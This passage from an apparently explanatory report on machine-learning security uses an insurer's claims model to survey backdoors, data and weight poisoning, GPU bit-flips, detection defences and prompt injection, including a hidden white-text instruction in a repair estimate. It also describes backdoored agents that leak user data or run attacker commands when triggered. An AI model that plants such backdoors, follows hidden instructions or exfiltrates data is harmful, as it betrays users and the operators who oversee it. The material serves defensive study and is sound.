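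When δ is above zero, as it is with DP-SGD, the allowances add up along the chain and the guarantee weakens. Ma and colleagues show that an attacker who can poison enough records might then succeed completely, which their bound rules out when δ = 0. They also designed attacks on two simpler private training methods. These attacks worked once the attacker could poison enough records, but they did less damage than the theory allows. Either private training resists poisoning better than the bound suggests, or better attacks exist.

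### How many poisoned claims the bound covers

Suppose a claim can be labelled "fraud" or "not fraud", randomised training gives the wrong label with probability 0.1, and δ = 0. After an attacker changes k training records, the probability of a wrong label is at most 0.1 · e^(kε). Most training runs still give the right label if this bound is below 0.5, which requires e^(kε) to be below 5 and kε below about 1.61.

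| ε | Changed records covered | Upper bound on the wrong label's probability with one record more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 160 | 0.5003 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0 | No useful limit, since the formula gives about 298 |

At ε = 8, the proof does not cover even one changed record. One poisoned claim might not change the label, but the proof can't rule it out. A positive δ reduces the coverage further. With ε = 0.1, a δ of 0.001 lowers it from 16 records to 15.

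The guarantee covers the majority vote over many training runs, not any single trained model. With 16 poisoned records and ε = 0.1, nearly half of all runs could give the wrong label without violating the guarantee. An insurer that trains and deploys only one model might get one of those runs. To use the guarantee, it would have to train many models and take the majority vote of their outputs on each claim.

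The insurer would also need those runs to estimate how often training gives the wrong label. Using a formula from Cohen and colleagues, it would need 66 runs that all gave the same label to show, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that a different label has a probability below 0.1. It could then establish that replacing any 16 records would leave the majority label unchanged, but it still would not know which label is correct or whether its data is already poisoned. If an attacker has already planted 100 records, the insurer could obtain a valid certificate for the wrong label.

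Sixteen is also a small share of the insurer's 200,000 claims. A dishonest garage that contributed to 40 claims could influence 40 records. Experimenters have planted backdoors in language models with 250 documents. Covering 250 records in this example would require ε below about 0.0064, and the noise needed for that would probably make the model much less accurate.

### Certificates against backdoors

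An attacker who uses a backdoor normally changes both the training data and the later input, so a separate guarantee for each is not enough. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) gives a combined guarantee by treating the whole process, from the training set and new input to the final label, as one randomised procedure. Noise added during training limits the effect of changed records, and noise added to the input limits the effect of the trigger.

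To combine the limits, the method uses a privacy profile, which lists the smallest possible δ for every value of ε. The profile contains more information than a single pair of ε and δ values, so it gives a tighter result. Software merges the profiles for training and input into one. The main theorem uses the merged profile to calculate how far the winning label's probability could fall and how far the runner-up's could rise. If the winner stays ahead in every permitted case, no attack within the limits can change the label. For ten changed records, the cases range from ten additions and no removals to ten removals and no additions.

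The theorem also covers a method that needs no noise during training. The developer divides the training set into, say, 100 parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. Ten changed records can affect at most ten models, so the other 90 vote as before. The proof uses a hypothetical random choice of one of the 100 models to fit this method into the definition of differential privacy. One changed record then affects the result with a probability of at most 1 in 100, which gives ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

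That is a very weak privacy guarantee, because an organisation that published each person's record with a probability of 1 in 100 would also meet it. Privacy mathematics can therefore certify that a training method resists poisoning even when the method does little to protect anyone's privacy.

The tests used MNIST, with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small colour photographs for training. Both have ten classes. The model was ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet. For both datasets, the experiments produced certificates against joint attacks, both with DP-SGD training and with training on separate parts of the data. The share of test images that were correctly classified and certified fell as the permitted attack grew.

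These certificates are still far from practical for language models. Certifying DP-SGD requires training many models, which is feasible for ResNet18 on one graphics processor but not for a model with billions of weights. Adding noise to pixels has no simple equivalent for words. The certificates also cover only a choice among fixed labels, so they would suit a model that chooses among the insurer's three queues but not one that writes letters to claimants.

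Even for images, the certificates cover only the records used in the final training. They don't cover the ImageNet network from which that training started. An insurer that fine-tuned an open-weight model this way would have no guarantee against a backdoor already in the downloaded model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a dishonest supplier. A bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any decision it wants by slightly altering any application, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

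Their first construction works with any model and uses digital signatures, which are also used to prove who issued a file. The supplier adds a small circuit that treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit determines the model's output. Only someone with the secret key can make valid signatures, so the bank could test the model for years without triggering the circuit. An expert who examined the weights might notice the circuit but still could not produce an input that activates it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues found that most natural versions of this backdoor also survive further training, so fine-tuning might not remove it.

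This construction assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. An algorithm is efficient if its running time doesn't grow too quickly as the problem gets larger.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and fixed. The supplier draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction, and adding the key to an input then reverses the model's answer. An efficient test that could distinguish these weights from truly random ones would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers assume are hard. A second version,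 for another type of one-layer network, relies on a different assumption.

The supplier tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could therefore demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed program on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model, unless the bank also controlled the random numbers. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain the key.

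The result limits what a customer can certify about a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. Even if someone invented a training method that produced perfectly robust models, a dishonest supplier could produce a model that no efficient test could distinguish from a robust one, even though every input had an adversarial example. Randomized smoothing avoids part of this problem because its guarantee applies to the smoothed version, whatever the original model is like. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that a supplier who knows the noise level can plan for larger changes to the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, add that the supplier can make the model wrong everywhere near a chosen input, so the smoothed answer is stable but wrong.

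### How far the result reaches

The first construction covers any model, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the second applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of a pre-trained model.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to networks with many layers. The supplier's key is a pattern that, when added to any input, leaves the output almost unchanged. A fraudster could add it to a photograph and still get nearly the same score as for the original. The honest and backdoored networks have almost the same distribution of weights, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. Honest networks of this type contain such patterns too. The dishonest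 supplier knows one, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can find one efficiently.

Their proof also has conditions: the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Language models normally learn their first layer, so the proof does not cover them. Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the 2022 lattice construction because an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than those the key provides. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no real advantage, even if it is impossible to detect.

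An attacker who can only poison training data has far less power than a supplier. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot have this kind of protection. If training on those examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger rule too.

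Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models told triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 per cent. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights. Under this rule, both sides' models did no better than guessing on new inputs, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

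The defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, which may be hard if the trigger is rare. Kaneko partly addressed this with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. The tool supplied good enough examples when the trigger was up to eight phrases that had to appear together, but usually failed at ten. The proof also does not cover clean-label attacks that design the poisoned inputs around a secret key, or backdoors written directly into the weights.

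A defender may also catch the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a model, receives a randomly chosen trigger and changes the model so that it behaves differently on the trigger but the same on almost everything else. The defender sees a model and one input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The paper proves that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. It also proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size. The random choice of trigger is essential because an attacker who could choose the trigger could easily hide it.

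Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved this for tasks whose correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. The insurer's parts model might perform such a task, if the price of a repair is close to the sum of the prices of its parts. In simplified form, the insurer would add a random list of parts to the real list, run the model on the combined list and the random list separately, and subtract the second price from the first. It would repeat this with other random lists and combine the results. The model never receives the real list alone, so a backdoor that depends on that list is unlikely to activate. Nobody has found a comparable pattern for sorting written claims correctly.

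### What a privacy guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy can serve both security and privacy, so changing it for one can affect the other. In the two-label example, raising ε from 0.1 to 1 to gain accuracy cuts the number of poisoned records the guarantee covers from 16 to 1. If the insurer's privacy office alone chooses ε, it also decides how much protection the security team can prove. A team that drops differential privacy because a dataset contains no personal data would also lose that protection. Other measures can conflict too. Duddu and colleagues note that adversarial training can make membership inference easier.

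Differential privacy is a property of the training algorithm, so it gives no information about who ran the algorithm or what happened to the weights afterwards. An ordinary training run and a private one could, by chance, produce the same file, so the insurer cannot confirm the guarantee by inspecting a checkpoint. A dishonest supplier could train a model with DP-SGD as promised and then write a backdoor into the weights. An administrator could replace the checkpoint with one that has no guarantee.

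The mathematics of hidden backdoors comes closer to showing who made a model. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest developer could plant a secret pattern in a network and later reveal it to prove authorship. Anyone could check the claim by running the network on two inputs and comparing the outputs, but only the developer could efficiently produce such a pattern. The proof depends on the network's first layer, however, so it could still succeed after someone altered the later ones. The insurer needs a signature or hash that covers every weight to know that the whole file is unchanged.

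## Experiments that tamper with training data and model weights

The guarantees based on differential privacy cover only a few poisoned records and do not show how many an attacker would need in practice. Researchers measure that number by poisoning their own models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran what was then the largest such experiment on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

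Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents could poison a model, whatever the size of its training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of that data, such as 0.1 per cent. Large models would then be hard to poison, because they learn from so much text. At 0.1 per cent, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

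### 250 documents

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the clean text, and ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

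Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output, which measures how unpredictable the text is. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

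The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

Nobody has established why 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must update its weights on poisoned text a certain number of times before it learns the behaviour. Their tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, give this some support. They trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they packed more of them into each batch. A model updates its weights once per batch, so this is what would happen if the number of updates mattered.

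The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to the insurer's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

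The number of poisoned examples an attack needs varies more when other settings change. In one series of tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. An insurer therefore cannot treat 250, or any other published figure, as a safety limit for its own training.

### More harmful behaviour needs more poison

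Training a model to produce gibberish is easy and not very useful to a criminal. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also left open whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant.

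*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands or using other software. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download and run a program from the attacker's website. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then trained the models to act as agents using only clean data.

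The most effective poisoned documents were ordinary prose, such as technical notes that stated the rule as if it were normal practice. They worked better than sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. The finished 4-billion-weight agent issued the harmful command for 10.5 per cent of test prompts when the trigger was a rare string of symbols, and for 92.7 per cent when it was file paths that contained a particular company's name. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the harmful command, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower.

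Using a company's name as the trigger also saves the attacker a step. Someone has to send a rare string to the model, but the company's name can already be in its own files. If an insurer's claims model had a backdoor triggered by the insurer's name, honest claimants would set it off by greeting the company by name in a letter.

Hu and colleagues then reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, using the rare string. The agent issued the command for 1.4 per cent of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. The documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiment. The 1.4 per cent result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a complex behaviour takes much more poisoned data than a simple one.

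A dose of 0.1 per cent is 100 million tokens in this case, and an outsider may be able to plant that much. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text that model developers take from Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a pretraining dataset.

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are at greater risk. In Hu and colleagues' tests with file paths, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1 per cent for the smallest agent to 92.7 per cent for the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite for a subtler effect, making models favour one name over another by planting comments in public discussions. After instruction tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with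 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. The two attacks target different behaviours and use different triggers, and all of these models are far smaller than the ones most companies use.

### Poisoned records of an agent's actions

Companies often train a small, cheap agent on records of what a larger one saw at each step and what it did next. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, poisoned such records so that the trained agent would send a user's private information to an attacker's server whenever a trigger appeared. They tested the attack on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and on WebArena, in which agents use websites.

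In the simplest version, the attacker supplies some of the training records. Adding 40 poisoned records to a dataset of about 4,000 customer-service records produced no leaks. With 80, the agent leaked data in about 1 per cent of tasks, and with 100, in 97 per cent. A company that tested its training process with 80 poisoned records would have wrongly concluded that it was fairly safe. For the web agent, 225 poisoned records among 45,000 were the fewest that had any effect, and with 454 the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

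An attacker can also poison the records without directly altering the company's data. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or in the output of a software tool, and the large agent follows them while the company is recording it. The small agent then learns from the records to do the same. Boisvert and colleagues compared this attack with ordinary prompt injection. Before training, the same hidden instructions worked on the small agent in 17 per cent of customer-service tasks and 41 per cent of web tasks. After training on the poisoned records, they worked in 100 per cent of customer-service tasks and 92 per cent of web tasks.

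The poisoned agents also performed their tasks better, because most of the records were good. The customer-service agent completed 44 per cent of its tasks, up from 23 per cent before training. A company that judged the training by this figure would have considered it a success.

Microsoft's security researchers have studied a similar risk in coding agents, which write and run software. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let an attacker run programs on a user's machine. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which tests an attack in which someone fine-tunes an open-weight model, plants a backdoor and publishes the result for others to download.

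The experiments covered two models, three coding programs and three kinds of harm: stealing data, altering it and making the system unusable. The attack success rate reached 96.2 per cent. Planting the backdoor initially made the models worse at coding, which might have put users off. Syros and colleagues fixed this with a short period of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The backdoor remained, and some of the backdoored models then scored higher than the clean original on standard tests, so a company choosing a model by its test scores could pick a backdoored one.

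The attack barely worked unless the models learned to mention the trigger in their written reasoning before acting on it. A company that logs an agent's reasoning would therefore have had a chance to notice the attack, although a later attack may not need this step.

### Changing the weights directly

An attacker who can modify a model's saved weights does not need to poison any data. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to working agents by editing fewer than ten neurons. A neuron is a small unit in the network that responds to certain patterns in the input and pushes the output in a particular direction. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that removing them barely changes what the model does. The method, Lazarus, rewrites a few dormant neurons so that they respond to a trigger and each pushes the model to produce one token of the attacker's command.

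In an agent model with 8 billion weights, the researchers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons, using 23 recorded sessions to set the new values. The agent then issued the command in at least 98.8 per cent of sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the harmless sessions they tested. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was harder to control. Editing six neurons worked in 51 per cent of triggered sessions with 23 examples and in 84 per cent with about 2,400. The edited Qwen model's scores on tests of mathematics and computer tasks stayed close to the original's.

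The number of neurons an attacker must edit depends on the length of the command, because each neuron supplies about one token. The insurer's claims model outputs only a queue name, so an attacker might need to edit just one or two neurons. However, Zeng and colleagues did not test models that sort text.

Claude Code, an AI agent running the Opus 4.5 model, discovered the central idea behind the backdoor technique in February 2026. Attackers may therefore need less expertise than the mathematics suggests, but they still need access to the weights. An administrator's stolen password would give them that access, so a company that trains its own models is exposed too. Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

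### Faults in GPU memory

An attacker who cannot write to the checkpoint may still be able to damage the copy in a server's memory. Rowhammer, an attack that flips stored bits, had affected ordinary computer memory for years. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used an attack called GPUHammer to show that Rowhammer also works on the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They tested it on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card.

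Flipping a single bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. This can happen because computers store a weight as a fraction and an exponent, much like scientific notation. In the common 16-bit format, changing the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311 and overwhelms the other weights in the calculation.

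The attacker must run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when a cloud provider shares one card between customers. NVIDIA advised switching on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits and uses them to repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, ECC slowed AI models by up to 10 per cent and used 6.25 per cent of the memory. Some newer chips, including NVIDIA's H100, correct errors inside the memory. An insurer that rents servers can ask whether ECC is on and whether other customers use the same GPU.

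GPUHammer is better suited to sabotage than to fraud, because the insurer would soon notice a claims model that got nearly everything wrong. The edits in Lazarus, by contrast, leave normal performance almost unchanged. An attacker who wanted to plant a backdoor through memory faults would have to flip particular bits in particular weights, which is much harder than flipping one bit that breaks the model.

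### Filtering the training data

The obvious defence against poisoning is to remove the bad examples before training, but developers' existing filters for web text mostly check quality, and poisoned text can be well written. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran a widely used quality filter on Poison Fountain, a collection of deliberately corrupted text. The filter rated 42.6 per cent of it good enough to keep, compared with 11.2 per cent of real English web pages. The filters did no better on data from three published poisoning attacks, where the share of poisoned text they kept was always within 6.4 percentage points of the share of matching clean text they kept.

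Filters for fine-tuning data have less data to check, but they have not done much better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which is mainly about poisoning that extracts private data, tested several filters on a mix of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones. Most filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half.

Boisvert and colleagues screened their agent records with four guardrail models, language models trained to flag unsafe content. When the attacker supplied the records directly, no guardrail caught more than 8 per cent of the poisoned ones. One of them, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 52 per cent of the clean customer-service records, apparently because they contained personal data such as addresses and card numbers. Insurance claims are full of personal data, so the insurer could expect the same problem.

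Of the four, only AprielGuard did much better on web records that contained hidden instructions, catching 69 per cent of them with no false alarms. The other three each caught less than 7 per cent. AprielGuard still left more than 370 poisoned records in the web dataset, and 225 had been enough to cause some leaks in the earlier test.

Filters can find most of the poisoned examples in some kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for datasets that combine images and text, found at least 90 per cent of the poisoned examples in each of 19 datasets, while three older filters averaged between 7 and 47 per cent. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a filter for recordings of spoken commands usually removed more than 98 per cent of the poison and never removed more than 8 per cent of the clean data. Yet a filter that removed 99 per cent of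 the poison left 54 poisoned recordings, and a few dozen were enough for the attack to work.

If the damage depends on the number of poisoned examples left after filtering, as Souly and colleagues' result suggests, an attacker can compensate for the filter by planting more. Removing 99 per cent of the poison would make the attack 100 times weaker if the damage depended on the percentage of poison instead. The attacker may also choose examples that look normal even to an informed defender. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that work on the data, including versions tuned to the exact attack and target, and found that poisoning can survive them.

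### Scanning a finished model

A company that downloads a checkpoint usually cannot see the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. Many companies scan model files for malicious code, and the popular safetensors format prevents such code from running when a user loads the file. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that neither measure checks how the model behaves, so neither detects a backdoor in the weights.

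Some scanners, such as Trigger in the Haystack, look for the trigger itself. Trigger in the Haystack lets a suspect model write freely, in the hope that it will repeat poisoned text it memorised during training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts had anything to do with it. That text would not have activated the backdoor, though it might have given an investigator a clue.

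*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) presents a method for finding which task an attacker has poisoned. In three runs on 108 poisoned models, the method identified the correct task for 53 to 56 of them, and it wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Strong backdoors were easier to find. When the method was given the task to examine, it detected 45 to 49 of the 53 models in which the attack worked at least 60 per cent of the time. It did worst on the models with the least poison.

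Boisvert and colleagues tried Watch the Weights, a method that compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and flags inputs that make unusual use of the differences. It flagged every attack, but also 97 per cent of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks. The method has to learn what normal use looks like from examples, and the available examples did not resemble the agents' real work closely enough.

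Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector for the edited neurons in Lazarus. Without access to the original model, the detector found 91.4 per cent of edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent of clean ones. These rates are good for a first check, but they would produce many false alarms if tampering is rare. If one checkpoint in 1,000 has been edited, a company that scans 1,000 will get about 97 false alarms and probably one correct detection.

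| Defence | Poison or backdoors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard on web records supplied by an attacker (Boisvert and colleagues) | 3% of records | 0.6% |
| AprielGuard on web records with hidden instructions (Boisvert and colleagues) | 69% of records | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard on customer-service records supplied by an attacker (Boisvert and colleagues) | 8% of records | 52% |
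| Watch the Weights on agents in use (Boisvert and colleagues) | 100% of attacks | 97–100% |
| Search for the poisoned task (*Localize-and-Detect*) | 49–52% of models | 1 of 30 models |
| Search for edited neurons (Zeng and colleagues) | 91% of models | 10% |

Pogorelec reports that comparing a checkpoint with the original weights is more reliable. Ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights slightly, while Lazarus changes a few by a lot. The insurer could compare its fine-tuned checkpoint with the one it downloaded and look for neurons that changed far more than the rest. This would not reveal a backdoor already in the download, and it might miss one planted through poisoned claims, because the same training produces both that backdoor and the ordinary weight changes. No scan can rule out the undetectable backdoors that cryptographers have constructed for certain networks.

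The remaining option is to watch what an agent does. Boisvert and colleagues had versions of GPT-5 judge each action. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action in the web tasks without a false alarm, but in the customer-service tasks it caught none and flagged 89 per cent of the harmless ones. Sending data to another server is a normal part of some jobs, so a judge needs to know the user's goal and what the agent has already done.

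### Retraining on clean data

More training sometimes removes a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' tests on Llama, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success to almost zero when all the poisoned data came at the start. A backdoor that made Pythia switch to German faded more slowly during further pretraining, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

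Training against the specific behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on German questions with English answers, and about 100 of these examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30 per cent. Similar training brought the rate for Pythia close to zero. But this method works best when the defender already knows what the backdoor does, and a company that has just downloaded a model doesn't have that information.

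The agent experiments are less encouraging. Boisvert and colleagues took models whose earlier training data was a quarter or half poisoned and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The attack still worked more than 90 per cent of the time in customer-service tasks and every time in web tasks, even though the web agent's clean data came from the same source as its original training data. Hu and colleagues used far less poison and a complete clean training process. In their largest model, the file-path backdoor was as strong at the end of that process (92.7 per cent) as after the first clean stage (92.0 per cent).

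The amount of poison alone cannot explain these differences, since only 0.1 per cent of Hu and colleagues' training data was poisoned. They suggest that their documents taught the models a false fact about how to behave, and that later training on other subjects did not correct it. The insurer's fine-tuning could leave a backdoor in place for the same reason, because sorting claims may never involve the behaviour the attacker planted. Retraining is worth trying if the insurer suspects a problem, but the insurer would need to test the trigger afterwards and may not know what it is.

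### From attack success rates to a company's risk

In all of these experiments, the researchers themselves put the poison into the data or the weights and then supplied the trigger. A real attacker has to do both without being caught, and the experiments do not measure how often that happens. An attack success rate of 97 per cent therefore indicates what is likely to happen once someone has the necessary access, not how likely a company is to be attacked successfully.

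The fine-tuning results make claims handlers a more serious concern for the insurer than claimants. Most of the poisoned examples in these studies paired a trigger with an output that the attacker chose, and handlers can choose the labels while claimants cannot. If a handler mislabelled 100 claims, that would be only 0.05 per cent of the 200,000. The insurer could limit this risk by having a second person check a sample of each handler's labels, although a small sample would probably miss most of the 100.

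None of the studies tested a model that sorts insurance claims, so the insurer cannot tell from them whether an attack on its model would take 50 poisoned claims or 5,000. To find out, its engineers could add a harmless trigger to a copy of the training data, fine-tune a test model with different numbers of poisoned claims, and see how many it takes for the trigger to work. They could then check whether their filters and scanners detect the poisoning. The result would apply only to that kind of trigger, but it would be more relevant than a figure from a model that writes gibberish when triggered.

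The harm also depends on what the model is allowed to do. The backdoored agents were dangerous because they could run commands with the user's permissions. The claims model can only put a claim in the wrong queue, and a limit on what the insurer pays without human approval would cap the loss from each misrouted claim. If the insurer later gives the model access to its payment system, the same backdoor could cost far more without any further change to the weights.

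## Experiments that attack deployed models through their inputs

An attacker needs access to training data, model files or a server to poison a model or edit its weights, but evasion and prompt injection require only a way to submit input to the model, such as the insurer's claims form.

### Evading a fraud score

Many companies still use classifiers much simpler than language models to detect fraud and malware and to check documents. Suppose the insurer has an older fraud model that adds up points and refers any claim with 60 or more to investigators. A claim gets one point for every €200, 20 points if the policy is less than a month old, and 15 if there is no police report. A fraudster who claims €5,200 on a new policy without a police report scores 61. Claiming €4,900 instead lowers the score to 59.5, so the claim escapes investigation and the fraudster gives up only €300.

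A photograph gives the attacker far more to adjust. If changing one pixel by one shade moves a score by a thousandth of a point, changing 100,000 pixels by one shade each can move it by 100 points, and a person would not see the difference. When the changes are small, neural networks often behave enough like a simple sum of pixel effects for the attack to work, even though their calculations are more complex.

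Attackers outside a laboratory face limits on how they can change an input. A fraudster can lower the amount on an insurance claim but can't change the date the policy began, because the insurer recorded it. Someone who disguises malware has to keep it working. Battista Biggio and colleagues built this second limit into an early experiment, in 2013, on evading detectors of malicious PDF files. Their simulated attacker could add content to a file but not remove any, because removal might break the malicious code. The attacker could still get files past the detectors.

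A fraudster also sees only the insurer's decision, not the score, which slows the attack but doesn't stop it. If the test claims differ only in amount and the threshold lies between €1,000 and €10,000, each claim can halve the range, and ten narrow it to about €9. But each test is a real claim in a policyholder's name, so the insurer has ten chances to notice. If the insurer showed claimants their scores, a single claim could reveal how close they were to the threshold.

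Defences against evasion have a poor record. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers regularly broke published defences for image classifiers with variants of simple, known attacks. Some developers added a second model to detect altered images, but attackers fooled both models at once. Adversarial training gave meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of change included in the training. This evidence comes mostly from images, where an attacker can adjust every pixel, so the attacks' success rates don't carry over to a fraud score built from a dozen facts that the insurer can check.

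### How a hidden instruction reaches a language model

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens. For each claim, the insurer's software joins the system prompt, the claimant's form and the text of any attachments into that sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give priority to the system prompt. That priority is only learned, and nothing in the network prevents text in an attachment from affecting the output as an instruction would.

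Programmers largely solved SQL injection, a similar flaw in databases, by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Language models have no equally firm way to separate the two. They also have to interpret the attachment to do their job, and interpreting a sentence such as "this claim is urgent" means letting it influence the result.

Suppose a dishonest garage sends the insurer a repair estimate as a PDF. Below the list of parts, a line in white text on a white background states that the insurer has already verified the estimate and that the claim belongs in the pay-at-once queue. A claims handler who opened the file would see nothing unusual. The insurer's software extracts the text without its colours and adds it to the prompt, where the hidden line looks like any other. If the attack works, the model outputs "pay at once". The software accepts this output because it is one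 of the three permitted queue names, and the insurer pays the garage.

As with a backdoor, the damage depends on the model's permissions. Here the garage gains one payment, but if the model could search claimants' files and send emails, the garage could use the hidden line to request 50 medical reports. Anthropic gives a similar example in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests. In that example, an email contains hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows the instructions.

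### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

Developers have proposed many ways to stop models from following such instructions. Most tested their defence on a fixed list of known attacks, and many reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences with adaptive attacks. Some were designed to stop prompt injection, and the rest to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules.

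In each round of their automated attacks, a program proposes several versions of the malicious text, tries them on the defended model, scores how close each one came to succeeding, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising texts. In another, the attacking model also updates its own weights after each round, so it learns what works against that particular defence. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

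| Defence | How it works | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
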